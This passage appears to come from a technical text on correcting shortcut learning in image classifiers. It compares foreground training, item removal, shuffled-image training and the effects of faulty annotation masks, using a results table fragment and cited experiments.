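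| Unmarked part from another photograph | 1 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| Either of the last two | limit | 0.500 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Foreground training is therefore the safest of these edits when annotators miss objects, at least in a linear model, but it also corrects a shortcut least. On the clothing benchmark, however, foreground training corrected shortcuts best and item removal was the least reliable loss. A deep network can satisfy the item-removal loss by learning to recognise the disc over the item and lowering its confidence only when it sees one, so its predictions on complete images don't change. Foreground training is harder to satisfy because the network has to learn what the item looks like.

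Keeping the original images in training also matters. If the model is trained only on edited copies, $x_2$ is always zero and training never adjusts $w_2$, so part 2 can affect predictions on new images arbitrarily. Viviano and colleagues trained on shuffled images alone, and AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.50 in the test with pneumonia boxes and no planted bias. One possible cause is missing context. Another is that healthy patients have no boxes, so if shuffling covered their entire images, the network could distinguish sick from healthy patients by whether any part of the image was intact. That cue disappears when the test images are complete.

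Ghitu and colleagues tested faulty masks by shifting, misplacing, shrinking or enlarging the marks on irrelevant regions. Enlarging them harmed worst-group accuracy the most, and shrinking them had little effect. An enlarged mask covers part of the object, as does a background mask made by outlining the object too tightly. For penalties on the background, an outline that is too wide is therefore safer than one that is too tight. In foreground training, however, a wide outline is a drawback because any shortcut inside it, such as the rider in a box around a bicycle, stays in the edited copy.
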